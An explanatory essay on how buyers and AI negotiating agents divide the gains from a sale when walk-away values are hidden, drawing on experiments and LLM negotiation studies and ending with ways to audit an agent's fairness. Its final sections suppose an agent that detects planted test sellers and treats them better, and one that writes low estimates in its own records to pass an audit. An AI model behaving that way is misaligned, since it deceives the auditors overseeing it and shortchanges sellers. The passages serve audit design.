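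So human buyers who could have exploited what they knew mostly held back. This is somewhat reassuring for people who worry about buyers estimating a seller's value, but the sellers in the experiment always knew whether the buyer was informed and could punish him accordingly. An agent that quietly estimates a seller's value and presents itself as ignorant would have the information and still get the leniency people show to the uninformed. Huang and colleagues didn't test such secret knowledge.

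### When one player knows the sum

Earlier experiments hid the sum from one side only. In *Information in Ultimatum Games* (Croson, 1996), Harvard students divided $10, and each student played once. Proposers offered $4.50 on average when the responder knew the sum and $3.57 when she didn't. Responders who knew the sum refused 7 percent of offers. Those who didn't know it accepted substantially lower offers.

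In another version, Croson's proposers had to state their offers as percentages. When responders knew the sum, an offer of 40 percent was the same as an offer of $4, but those who heard percentages said they would have held out for more. They also refused more often, though the difference from the dollar version narrowly missed statistical significance. Croson suggests that people put more weight on fairness when the offer draws attention to shares. A price for a bicycle doesn't draw attention to shares, and the seller couldn't rely on a percentage that the agent announced, whereas the percentages in the experiment were true by design.

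In a three-player experiment reported in *Two-level ultimatum bargaining with incomplete information*, Guth, Huck and Ockenfels (1996) let one player offer an amount to two others, who then had to divide it between themselves. Only the first player knew whether the total was large or small. Most first players who had the large total offered two thirds of the small one.

Suppose the total is either $12 or $24. If it is $12, a proposer who offers two thirds of it, $8, keeps $4 and leaves enough for each of the other two players to get $4. A proposer with $24 who makes the same offer keeps $16, and the other players can't tell that this isn't an equal three-way split.

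How restrained people remain when nobody can see the sum depends partly on why they were restrained when it was visible. Klempt, in *Asymmetric Information in Simple Bargaining Games*, compared the ultimatum game with one in which the responder could not refuse an offer. Proposers demanded less when she could refuse, but the difference was slightly smaller if they knew more about the sum than she did. *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* describes a game in which the responder learned either the whole proposal or only one part of it. Proposers behaved less strategically the more she was able to learn.

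People can disagree about what is fair even when they know each other's values. If a chip is worth 30 cents to one player and 10 cents to the other, dividing 100 chips equally gives them $15 and $5, while dividing the money equally gives them $7.50 each. Kim and colleagues found that proposers generally favoured whichever idea of fairness suited them. Birkeland and Tungodden's *Fairness motivation in bargaining* describes pairs who earned money by typing and then divided it. All 15 pairs whose members had typed the same amount at the same rate of pay split the money equally, but about half of the other 97 pairs did not. A seller who had spent a weekend restoring the bicycle might expect more than half of the gain even if she knew every figure.

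### Meeting halfway between two offers

People who haggle can split the difference between the last two offers without knowing either side's walk-away value. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, looked for these even splits in seven datasets of successive offers. They counted an offer as an even split if its distance from the midpoint was at most half a percent of the gap between the last two offers. If offers were spread evenly across that gap, about 1 percent would count.

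| Setting | Negotiations | Offers that were even splits | Extra chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car dealers, United States | 21,734 | 18% | 12 points |
| Insurance injury claims, United States | 74,356 | 4% | 22 points |
| Television game show, Spain | 204 | 14% | 15 points |
| Auto-rickshaw rides, Jaipur | 2,058 | 19% | 6 points (not significant) |
| Houses, Colorado | 176 | 8% | 16 points (not significant) |
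| Trade tariffs, 1950–51 | 44,048 | 17% | 7 points |
| eBay | 6,976,776 | 12% | 8 points |

The last column compares even splits with other offers after allowing for how far the proposer had moved towards the other side. In most of these settings, people accepted an even split more readily than an offer that was slightly better for them, which is hard to explain by money alone. In the insurance negotiations and on eBay, a party was also more likely to propose an even split if the other side had just done so. The published version of the paper, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), adds that an even split is less likely to make the other side walk away.

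Most offers were not even splits, so splitting evenly is a common habit but not a firm rule. Some of the clustering may also come from round numbers, since $75 is a natural price to name between $50 and $100 anyway. People who propose even splits may also be easier to deal with in other ways. Keniston scripted the passengers' offers in some of the rickshaw negotiations, which removes part of this problem, and drivers there also seemed to accept even splits more often.

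Bargainers may regard the midpoint between their positions as fair because it divides the amount in dispute equally. Suppose the bicycle seller asks $90, and the agent refuses and offers $30. A buyer with a limit below $90 had to refuse, but a buyer with a higher limit might well have accepted, depending on what he expected to happen next. So $90 is the highest limit at which the refusal is sure to make sense. If the seller then refuses $30, by the same reasoning, $30 is the lowest walk-away value at which her refusal is sure to make sense. Both sides can therefore treat the range from $30 to $90 as the amount in dispute, with $60 as the equal split.

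Keniston and colleagues stress that this is not an equal split of the true surplus. The agent's principal would pay $100 and the seller would accept $20, and both had good reasons to refuse an offer they could have accepted. They see the same optimism in the data from Huang's experiment. When only the seller was fully informed, the most common offer was halfway between the buyer's own value and 10, the lowest value the seller might have. A buyer whose value was 70 would therefore offer 40, which splits the surplus equally if the seller's value is 10 but gives the seller only a quarter of it if the seller's value is 30.

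### The bicycle with two opening offers

If the seller needs $20, the price of $60 happens to be the true midpoint. Splitting the difference gives an equal division only if the two offers have the same sum as the two walk-away values. Here the offers ($90 and $30) and the walk-away values ($100 and $20) both add up to $120.

Now let the agent answer the same request for $90 with $10 instead of $30. The principal's limit is still $100.

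| Agent's opening offer | Halfway price | Share of a seller who needs $20 | Share of a seller who needs $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $60 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| $10 | $50 | 3/8 | 1/6 |

The agent saves its principal $10 by opening $20 lower. It does this without lying, and it can still offer to meet the seller exactly halfway. The seller can check that the offer is the midpoint, but not whether $10 was a reasonable opening bid, because a buyer who would pay no more than $60 might also have opened there.

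The rule uses the latest two offers, so the agent can also gain by conceding slowly. Suppose the agent offers $10, the seller lowers her price from $90 to $70, and the agent then proposes the midpoint of $10 and $70, which is $40. At that price, a seller who needs at least $20 gets a quarter of the surplus, and one who needs at least $40 gets nothing. The proposal looks like a big concession because the agent has raised its offer by $30, while the seller has lowered her price by only $20.

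Sellers have some protection against extreme openings. Keniston and colleagues found that sellers were less likely to propose an even split after a very low offer, so an agent that opened at $1 might get a worse response than one that opened at $10. But sellers can judge only how far apart the offers are. An agent that negotiates for thousands of buyers could learn by trial how low it can open before sellers stop meeting it halfway, but a person selling one bicycle can't experiment in the same way.

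### What a seller can object to

A greedy proposer may be restrained by his own conscience and by the risk that the other side will refuse an unfair offer. Hidden values weaken both restraints. A buyer who wants to think well of himself can assume that the seller needs very little, so that a low offer seems fair. The seller may be willing to refuse an unfair offer on principle but fail to recognise it as unfair because she doesn't know how much the buyer stands to gain.

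The seller can still complain that a price is far below the going rate, or that the agent won't meet her halfway. Both sides can see these things, and the field evidence suggests that people take the second complaint seriously. But she can't tell from either one what share of the surplus she is getting. The fairness norm also hasn't disappeared in the laboratory, where sellers who knew nothing about the buyer's value still got more than a third of the surplus in completed deals. But humans made those offers, and an agent will act as if it had a conscience only to the extent that someone has trained or instructed it to.

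Huang and colleagues propose a further experiment in which both sides learn the true values after the deal. A buyer who valued the item at 90 but offered 40 would know that the seller would later learn his value. That might make buyers more generous, or it might make sellers more cautious about accepting. In a real sale, someone would first have to establish the true values.

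## How do AI agents divide the gain when walk-away values are hidden?

In most experiments with AI negotiators, the experimenters choose each agent's walk-away value. They might tell one agent to pay at most $100 for a bicycle and another to sell for no less than $20, then let the two bargain. A bicycle is worth nothing to a language model, so the model's only walk-away value is the one in its instructions. Neither agent sees the other's instructions, but the experimenters know both values and can calculate each side's share of the surplus from the agreed price.

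An agent's average share of the surplus depends on how the experimenters treat failed deals. Suppose one seller's agent wins 60 percent of the surplus when it sells, but sells only 70 percent of the time. Another wins 50 percent and sells 95 percent of the time. The first has the higher average if only completed deals are included, but if failed deals count as zero, it averages 42 percent and the second averages 47.5 percent.

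Agents also sometimes accept deals at a loss. If the seller's minimum is $40 and her agent accepts $35 from a buyer who would pay $100, her share of the gain is about −8 percent and the buyer's is 108 percent. An average share close to one half can include such deals.

### Nearly every deal, but slowly

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a supply-chain problem in which only the buyer knows how strong demand for the product is. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. The quantity determines the firms' combined profit, and the payment divides it between them. The prompts contained the payoff formulas and the odds of each level of demand, but no advice about what to offer or how to interpret the other side's offers.

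Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and earned 95.4 percent of the largest possible joint profit, not counting the cost of delay. People in the sealed-offer experiments earned about 86 percent, but their task was harder because both values were hidden and each side could make only one offer.

The agents took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational bargainers. In the model, each round of delay shrinks the profit, and the agents lost 21 to 34 percent of the possible profit this way. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test and don't claim it measures the real cost of waiting. Two programs can exchange offers within seconds, so waiting probably costs close to nothing in the sale of a used bicycle.

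The strongest models bargained for more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) but realised more of the possible profit (98.9 percent against 91.0 percent). The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and 0.0 percent for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. Such a check is easy to build because it uses only the limit set by the agent's own principal, for example by blocking any price above $100.

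AI agents can reach agreement often and still divide the gain unequally. Liang and Xu cite Kirshner and colleagues (2026), who found that AI agents were more eager than humans to reach agreement, which raised the total gain but could make its division less equal.

### The same model on both sides

In some of the negotiations, Liang and Xu had the same model play both buyer and seller. The buyer's share of the surplus differed greatly between providers:

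| Provider | Buyer's average share | Range across the provider's models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 70% | 53–91% |
| Google (Gemini) | 50% | 44–54% |
| OpenAI (GPT) | 40% | 38–42% |

The average across all nine models was 53.5 percent, close to an equal split, but the division varied by model. Sellers would usually do badly when both sides used Qwen and well when both used GPT. Differences in ability can't explain these shares, because the two sides were equally able. The models must have played the two roles differently, for example by conceding more readily as a seller.

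Gemini's average of 50 percent could include many lopsided deals, just as a random price can be fair on average, so these figures don't show that it is the fairest negotiator. Perfectly rational bargainers wouldn't always split the gain equally in this game, because one side may be more patient and the buyer has private information. Liang and Xu compare the agents with these rational bargainers and don't propose a standard of fairness.

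A more capable model won a larger share of the surplus when both models came from the same provider. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, for instance, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent. This pattern did not hold across providers. Against other providers' models, Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent as a seller, while Google's strongest took 48 percent as a seller and 67 percent as a buyer.

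The shares also changed when the agents could exchange only numbers. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent. With Google's two more capable groups of models, the seller's share rose instead. Conversation therefore affects the division, but a person hiring an agent can't assume that conversation will help her side.

### Patience as an instruction

The strongest influence on the division in Liang and Xu's experiments was a number in the prompt that told each agent how patient to be. The theory of alternating offers shows why this number matters so much. In the earlier bicycle calculation, each round of delay reduced both sides' gains to the same fraction. Now let the buyer keep a fraction β of his gain and the seller a fraction σ of hers. If the buyer gets a share x when he proposes and the seller gets a share y when she does, each leaves the other just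 enough to accept:

- x = 1 − σy
- y = 1 − βx

Substituting the second line into the first gives x = (1 − σ)/(1 − βσ). If both fractions are 0.9, a buyer who makes the first offer pays about $57.89 to a seller who needs at least $20, as before. If β rises to 0.95 and σ stays at 0.9, the buyer gets 69.0 percent of the surplus and the price drops to about $44.83.

For a human buyer, β describes how much he loses by waiting. An AI agent loses nothing by waiting and acts on whatever figure its prompt contains. A principal who needs the bicycle tomorrow can still write 0.95 in the prompt instead of 0.9, and if the other side believes it, he saves about $13. Liang and Xu call the principal's real loss from delay his economic patience and the figure in the prompt the agent's strategic patience. In classical bargaining theory the two are the same.

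The patience figures accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the design explained. The models' capability, the buyer's level of demand and the choice of who proposed first accounted for the rest. That percentage depends partly on how widely Liang and Xu varied each factor, so it doesn't measure how important patience is in general. Both agents knew both patience figures. In a private sale, the seller's agent would see only what the buyer's agent did and claimed, and a claim about patience would be no easier to check than one about a walk-away value.

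When patience is hidden, a principal can also get a larger share without misstating his walk-away value. The equal-gains price is $60 however patient either side is, but at $44.83 the seller gets only 31 percent of the gain. In the experiments, though, the best patience setting varied with the model and the role, so choosing the highest possible number isn't always wise.

### What training rewards

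A developer can also change how an agent bargains by training it. Before they trained any models, Bergemann and colleagues ran their tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The agents made formal offers through a channel separate from their messages, so a price mentioned in a message didn't count as an offer.

The most successful model opened with extreme prices and then conceded enough to close the deal. It won the largest share of the surplus and completed the most deals. As a buyer, the model that conceded most readily got the smallest share and completed the fewest deals. The five models differ in many ways besides toughness, so this doesn't prove that conceding caused the poor results. But Bergemann and colleagues cite similar evidence from Green and Plunkett (2022), whose older software, trained on eBay records, did better than humans by opening more aggressively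 and bargaining for longer.

Weaker models did well only on expensive items, where the two walk-away values were further apart and mistakes mattered less. The strongest models won a similar share of the gain regardless of the item's value.

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate example negotiations generated by having a model play against itself. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals they made. The models had learned to hold out for good terms, and did so equally well on cheap and expensive items, even against opponents they hadn't met in training.

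In the second stage, the models bargained against a fixed opponent and received a score. They tried each negotiation several times, and training made them more likely to bargain as they had in the attempts that scored above average. The models closed more deals again, but lost part of the extra surplus they had gained in the first stage.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the scoring, which didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a deal at a loss. Suppose a seller needs $40 and the buyer will pay only $30, so the right outcome is no deal. If walking away and selling for $30 earn the same score, training doesn't teach the model that walking away is better. In the formal definition of the game, though, a deal at a loss has a payoff of minus infinity. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for such deals and training against more varied opponents.

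They judge a negotiator by whether it respects its own limit, how much surplus it wins, and how often it makes a deal. None of these measures counts an equal split as a success. A developer could reward equality in a simulator, where both values are known, for example by scoring each deal by the smaller of the two gains. But the agent still wouldn't see the seller's value while bargaining. If half the sellers in training needed $20, the other half needed $40, and they gave no clue which, the most the agent could learn is a price that works well on average, such as $65.

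### A market for real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment with goods people actually owned. The company, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then traded on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

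Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market whose deals didn't count. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Among the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus sellers got $3.64 more on average. Across all 782 deals, an Opus seller got an estimated $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid an estimated $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. They may be somewhat too high as measures of bargaining skill, because Anthropic notes that Opus could also have found better opportunities.

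One of the goods was a broken folding bicycle. Haiku sold it for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. In the published exchange for the $65 sale, the buyer's agent began by saying it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent then asked for about $75, the buyer's offered $55, and they split the difference.

If the buyer would have paid up to $100 for this bicycle, the seller got at most 38 percent of the gain at $38, even if she would have given it away. If her minimum was $30, a price of $65 would have split the gain equally. But $100 was the budget Anthropic gave everyone, and the buyer's agent had advertised for any kind of bicycle, so a broken one may have been worth less to the buyer.

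Anthropic recorded the lowest prices sellers said they would accept. When it tested the effect of aggressive instructions, it calculated how much of the range between the minimum and the asking price each seller's agent captured. The published comparison of Opus and Haiku uses prices and doesn't include the share of this range that each model captured.

Even that figure would not be a share of the surplus, because it uses the seller's asking price instead of the buyer's limit. Suppose a seller needs at least $20, asks for $70 and gets $60 from a buyer who would pay up to $100. Her agent has captured 80 percent of the range between her minimum and her asking price, but only half of the surplus. The price gaps can't be converted into shares without the buyers' limits either. An extra $2.68 is 13 percent of a $20 surplus and 27 percent of a $10 surplus.

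Participants gave Opus and Haiku deals nearly the same average fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). An average near 4 can result from everyone thinking the deals are balanced or from opposite complaints canceling out. Participants rated the deals after seeing their results from all four markets, so they had some basis for comparing prices. To judge how the surplus was divided, they would also have needed to know the other side's limits, which Anthropic doesn't mention showing them.

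Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. This is plausible, but the survey was too small to rule out a moderate preference for the stronger model, Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A preference for Opus would have been statistically significant by the usual standard only if at least 20 people had shared it.

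### Telling an agent to be kind

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while one wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Items from sellers who wanted an aggressive agent sold for about $6 more. But these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and once Anthropic controlled for this, the instruction had no significant effect on the sale price. Buyers who wanted aggressive agents didn't pay less either.

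Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, in which employees at six offices each brought a book and talked to Claude about their reading tastes for about five minutes. An agent then tried to swap each person's book for one they would like. The participants also ranked ten books, so that Anthropic could score how well the agents had served them. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

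Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that 201 employees took part. The results of "ruthless" and cooperative agents differed by only 0.02, compared with 0.12 between Opus and Haiku, on a scale that Colliander (2026) gives as 0 to 1 in *AI ska förhandla din lön*. But Loupia also reports that cooperative agents ended up with a lower-ranked book twice as often, so some people did noticeably worse even though the average difference was small.

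This suggests that a principal can tell an agent to consider the other side without losing much on average. The evidence is weaker for a sale than for a book swap. In a swap, both people can get a book they prefer, so an agent can often help the other person without hurting its own principal. When agents bargain over the price of a bicycle, every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. The small difference also doesn't show that cooperative agents divided the gains equally, because it concerns how well each agent served its own principal.

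Other research has found that instructions strongly affect results. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) ran a competition in which agents with prompts from 286 people took part in 182,812 negotiations. Liang and Xu report that the competition showed the strategy in the prompt to be a central influence on the results, and Colliander reports that warm agents did better. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model the same, varied who wrote the prompts, and found that the agents' results reproduced and even amplified differences between the writers. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat in tension with this result.

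The findings may conflict less than they seem to. "Be aggressive" describes an attitude, whereas a good prompt can contain a plan for the whole negotiation or a specific number, such as the patience figure. Prompts will also explain more of the differences in a study where everybody uses the same model. Anthropic's test was fairly crude, since Claude judged from each interview whether the person had asked for aggression.

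An agent can be warm without being generous, writing friendly messages while conceding very little. In Bergemann's tournament, the model that conceded most easily did badly as a buyer. If warm agents do better for their own side, a friendly tone is no evidence that the other side is getting an equal share.

### When nobody assigns the values

An agent in a laboratory knows its own walk-away value exactly. An agent that works for a person has to learn the value from that person, and Project Swap shows how hard this can be. After a conversation about reading tastes, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it found that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the participants, rather than because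 they traded badly.

In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had understood his taste, but a second snowboard is usually worth much less than the first, so any calculation of his gain based on the agent's valuation would have been too high.

Suppose a principal who wants to buy a bicycle tells his agent that he would pay up to $100, but on reflection he would have stopped at $70. The seller would accept as little as $20, and the price is $60. By the agent's figures, each side gains $40. In fact the principal gains $10, a fifth of the true $50 surplus, even though the agent followed its instructions and the seller was honest.

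People may also deliberately misstate their limits to their own agents. A seller who needs at least $20 but wants her agent to bargain hard might tell it not to accept less than $40. A record of the limits sellers gave their agents can therefore contain the same exaggeration sellers have reason to use with buyers.

Some of the laboratory findings should still carry over to real sales. A weak model that accepts a loss when its limit is written in the prompt is unlikely to do better when the limit is vague. Liang and Xu describe a related result by Chen and Huang (2026), who had AI suppliers bargain with human retailers. The suppliers reproduced many patterns of human bargaining, but they behaved stably only when they were given a minimum profit to accept. The exact shares, 70 percent for Qwen buyers and 40 percent for OpenAI's, are less likely to carry over, because they come from particular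 models in a particular game and a new version of either model could change them.

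## Can anyone check whether a division was fair?

Laboratory researchers can calculate each side's share of the surplus because they chose both walk-away values. In a real sale, an auditor from, say, a regulator, a platform or the agent's developer could require the agent's records and learn the principal's limit from them, but only the seller knows her own limit. Asking her after the sale doesn't help much, because a seller who hopes for compensation has a reason to overstate it.

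### What one sale reveals

Suppose the bicycle sold for $60, and the auditor knows that the principal would have paid $100. The seller agreed to the price, so her walk-away value, s, was at most $60, and presumably it wasn't below zero. Her share of the surplus was (60 − s)/(100 − s), which is 60 percent if she would have given the bicycle away, half if she needed $20, and nothing if she needed the full $60. From the price and the principal's limit, the auditor can conclude only that her share was between 0 and 60 percent.

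An auditor can sometimes prove from the price that a division was unequal, but can never prove that it was equal. Under an equal-gains split, this principal should pay $50 even to a seller who needs nothing, so any seller who got $45 received less than half the gains. For every price from $50 up to just below the principal's limit, exactly one value of s makes the split equal, and the auditor can't tell whether that was the seller's value.

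Other evidence can narrow the range. If the seller can document that a neighbour offered her $40, and the auditor treats that offer as the least she would take, then at $60 she got at most a third of the surplus. Few bicycle sellers will have such a document.

### Why a refused offer proves little

The messages before the sale don't necessarily reveal the seller's walk-away value. Suppose she asked for $90, turned down $50 and then took $60. She might have needed more than $50, but a seller who needs only $20 can also gain by holding out.

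In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen (2024) set out what an observer can infer from offers on eBay. Their two weak assumptions are that nobody proposes or accepts a price that would leave them worse off, and that nobody walks away for good from a price that would leave them better off. The lowest price a seller proposes or accepts is therefore a ceiling on her walk-away value, and only a price she walks away from for good is a floor. If she counters a $50 offer with $70, the observer learns that her walk-away value is at most $70, but not whether it is above $50.

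The offers in a completed sale never set a lower limit on the seller's walk-away value, however long the two sides haggled, because the seller didn't walk away. Likewise, the buyer's offers never set an upper limit on the buyer's walk-away value.

Even quitting doesn't prove that an offer was below someone's walk-away value. People in ultimatum games regularly refuse money they could have kept because they find the offer insulting. So a seller who leaves at $50 may have a walk-away value of only $20.

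### What thousands of negotiations reveal

An economist who observes many negotiations can estimate how walk-away values are distributed without knowing any individual's. Suppose 100 sellers of similar cars each receive the same offer, and 56 accept, 20 walk away and 24 ask for more. The offer met the walk-away values of the 56 who accepted but not those of the 20 who left. The other 24 could be in either group, so between 56 and 80 sellers have walk-away values at or below the offer.

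Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, applied this reasoning to about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at American wholesale auctions. The range from 56 to 80 percent is his estimate for an offer $1,000 below the price a car's characteristics would predict. The seller sets a secret minimum, called a reserve price, and dealers bid against each other. If the highest bid is below the reserve, the top bidder and the seller can haggle by telephone, with the bid as the opening offer.

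The auction makes it much easier to estimate what buyers would pay. In a rising auction, a bidder has no reason to drop out before the price reaches his limit, so Larsen can estimate how those limits are distributed from the prices at which auctions end, allowing for the number of bidders. For cars sold by dealers, he estimates that the average buyer who bargains gains between $822 and $845, while the average seller gains between $1,171 and $3,088. The seller's range is far wider because Larsen can estimate her gain only from her responses.

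These figures put the sellers' share of the gains between about 59 and 79 percent. Larsen's data therefore suggest that sellers at these auctions do better than an equal split on average, probably in part because buyers have already bid against each other. But the estimate holds only if buyers and sellers are neutral towards risk and their values are independent, apart from features of the car that both sides can see. The range is also so wide that a buyer who thinks 60 percent for the seller is tolerable and 75 percent is not could not tell from it whether the split was fair. An average could also hide many lopsided deals, as it does under rules that are fair only on average.

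### Narrower estimates need more rational people

Larsen and Zhang (2022) say in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information* that bounds like these are too wide to show how people divide the surplus. They assume that each seller chose the best possible reserve price, which lets them get exact estimates from 131,443 cars sold by banks, manufacturers and other large companies.

Their method treats the reserve price as a choice from a menu. Suppose a reserve of $7,000 sells the car 70 percent of the time and brings in $4,900 on average, counting failed sales as zero. A slightly higher reserve sells it 68 percent of the time and brings in $4,800. With the higher reserve, the seller gives up $100 in average revenue but is 2 percentage points more likely to keep the car. If she is indifferent between the two, 2 percent of the car's value to her must equal $100, so she values the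 car at $5,000. A seller who values it more would pick a higher reserve.

Larsen and Zhang then place each side's result on a scale from 0 percent, what it would get if the other side named a final price, to 100 percent, what it could get by naming the price itself. Buyers reach 64 percent and sellers 62 percent. When the seller is a manufacturer, it reaches more than 90 percent and the buyer only 4 percent. The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because people who haggle may complete deals that a take-it-or-leave-it offer would lose. For the same reason, nearly equal percentages don't mean the two sides gained the same number of dollars.

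A bank that sells thousands of cars may well have learned which reserve price suits it, but a person selling one bicycle probably hasn't. An auditor who assumed she had chosen her asking price perfectly would calculate a precise but unreliable walk-away value for her.

Freyberger and Larsen avoid this assumption because many people on eBay are inexperienced. They studied 12,012 negotiations over 36 products. Under the two weak assumptions alone, the share of pairs who should have traded could be anything from the share who did to 100 percent. They then assumed that a seller with a higher first asking price never has a lower walk-away value. That can fail if both sides see something the economist can't, such as a cracked screen in a photograph. The resulting lower limit sometimes came out above the upper limit, so the assumption was false. They got consistent results when they assumed only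 that higher asking prices tend to go with higher walk-away values.

Under the study's preferred assumptions, for the median product, at least 37.3 percent of negotiations that should have ended in a deal failed. For one popular mobile phone, 27.6 percent of pairs traded and at least 50.8 percent should have, so at least 46 percent of the worthwhile deals were lost. These findings are useful evidence of waste, but they don't show how the pairs who traded divided the gain.

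Two features of the eBay study would cause further problems in an audit of AI agents. Freyberger and Larsen dropped the 54.3 percent of negotiations in which someone was bargaining with several people at once, because a person's walk-away value can change when another offer comes in, but a buyer's AI agent could easily talk to 20 sellers at once. The walk-away value, as they define it, also includes whatever the person could get elsewhere, so their method can't separate what keeping the bicycle is worth to the seller from what the neighbour would pay for it. It therefore can't help an auditor who thinks the first is the right starting point.

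### Planting sellers whose values the auditor knows

An auditor who can't discover a real seller's walk-away value can send a test seller and choose the value in advance. Ayres and Siegelman used a similar method with Chicago-area car dealers in the 1990s. Their paper, *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, reports more than 300 paired audits in which test buyers of different races and sexes followed the same bargaining script. The dealers quoted significantly lower prices to white men than to the others. Compared with white men, black men were quoted about $1,100 more and black women about $410 more.

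Black women fared worst in a smaller 1991 test summarised by Ayres (1995). Dealers asked them for more than three times the markup they asked of white men, and asked black men for more than twice the white men's markup. Both tests found that dealers treated the groups differently, but they differ on which group was asked for the highest markup, so the exact amounts are less reliable.

Goldberg (1996) found no significant difference between the prices that white and minority buyers paid in a national survey of household spending. This finding is compatible with the audits, because real customers can bargain in their own way and leave for another dealer, whereas testers must follow a script. A planted test therefore measures how a negotiator responds to a particular script, and the negotiator's real counterparts may end up paying different prices.

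To test an AI agent in this way, the auditor could create two sellers who offer the same bicycle, would accept as little as $20, and send messages with the same content, but only one writes like a native speaker. Because their walk-away values are equal, any consistent difference in price is also a difference in share. If the agent pays one seller $60 and the other $50, the first gets half of the $80 surplus and the second gets three eighths.

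Such tests are much cheaper to run with software than they were with car dealers. If the standard deviation of prices across negotiations is $15, the auditor needs about 140 negotiations with each seller to have a good chance of detecting a $5 difference in average price.

Interpreting the difference is harder. Ayres and Siegelman found some evidence that dealers were guessing customers' walk-away values from their race and sex, though the data didn't strongly support any single explanation. An agent trying to split the gain equally might do the same. Suppose sellers in one group usually need $40 and sellers in another usually need $20. With no better information, the agent pays them $70 and $60. If the auditor gives both test sellers a value of $30, one gets 57 percent of the surplus and the other gets 43 percent, so the agent fails the test because it was trying to equalise gains. An auditor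 who wants equal treatment of groups and one who wants equal gains can disagree about whether anything went wrong.

### Changing one number at a time

A better test for exploitation is to change the information the agent has and see how far its price moves. The auditor can play the principal as well as the seller, and so control both sides:

| What the auditor changes | Price from an agent that splits the gain | Price from an agent that takes what it can |
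|---|---|---|
| Convincing evidence that the seller needs $20 instead of $40 | Falls by $10, from $70 to $60 | Falls by $20, from $41 to $21 |
| The principal's limit rises from $100 to $120, with a seller who needs $20 | Rises by $10, from $60 to $70 | Stays at $21 |

The second change gives the clearer result, because the agent knows its principal's limit for certain but may only partly believe the evidence about the seller. If the limit rises, a fair agent should pass half of the increase on to the seller. An ordinary haggler with more money might also concede a little more, so the auditor has to measure how much more the agent concedes.

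This avoids a problem with only measuring shares. A fair agent that can't tell sellers who need $20 from sellers who need $40 may pay both $65. An auditor who demanded exactly half in every test would fail that agent, even though no one could do better.

### When the agent knows it is being tested

All of these tests rely on the agent treating a planted seller like a real one. Suppose it gives half of the surplus to sellers it takes for testers and a quarter to everyone else. If it recognises 80 percent of the testers, testers get 45 percent of the surplus on average. If it also mistakes 5 percent of real sellers for testers, real sellers get about 26 percent on average, but the auditor would report that the agent is nearly fair.

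A developer who keeps adjusting an agent until it does well on a standard set of tests may unintentionally end up with one that behaves well only with sellers like those in the tests. Test sellers are also often easy to spot, because they tend to have new accounts and tidy messages and never hand over the item for sale.

An auditor can make tests harder for the agent to recognize by copying real listings, using accounts with a trading history and completing some of the sales. The auditor can also compare test prices with what the agent pays in live sales of similar goods. If the agent pays testers $60 and real sellers $45 for the same model, that is suspicious, but it isn't proof, because the real sellers might have lower walk-away values. The auditor would have to know those values to be sure.

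### Reading the agent's own records

An AI agent can keep a fuller record of its decisions than most human buyers do. Suppose an auditor requires it to write down the principal's limit, its estimate of the seller's walk-away value and the price it is aiming for before each offer. Four sales might look like this, all with a limit of $100:

| Sale | Estimate of the seller's value | Midpoint | Price the agent aimed for | Final price |
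|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| B | $20 | $60 | $45 | $45 |
| C | $20 | $60 | $60 | $48 |
| D | $0 | $50 | $50 | $50 |

In sale B, the agent aimed for $15 below what it believed was the equal-gains price, so it broke the standard by its own figures. The auditor can establish this without any information about the seller.

Sale C is less clear, because the seller may have asked for $48 and the agent simply agreed. Whoever writes the standard would have to say whether the agent should have offered her $12 more than she asked for.

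Sale A passes, but the seller may really have needed $40 and received only a third of the surplus. Records like this can show that an agent applied the standard to what it believed, but not that its beliefs were true.

A selfish agent, or a developer who wants to look fair, can therefore get around the audit by recording low estimates. In sale D, the agent wrote that the seller would give the bicycle away, which makes $50 count as an equal split. The auditor can check whether the evidence supported that estimate and look for a pattern across many sales. But ordinary sales won't expose the bias, because a seller who needs $40 accepts $50 as readily as one who needs nothing.

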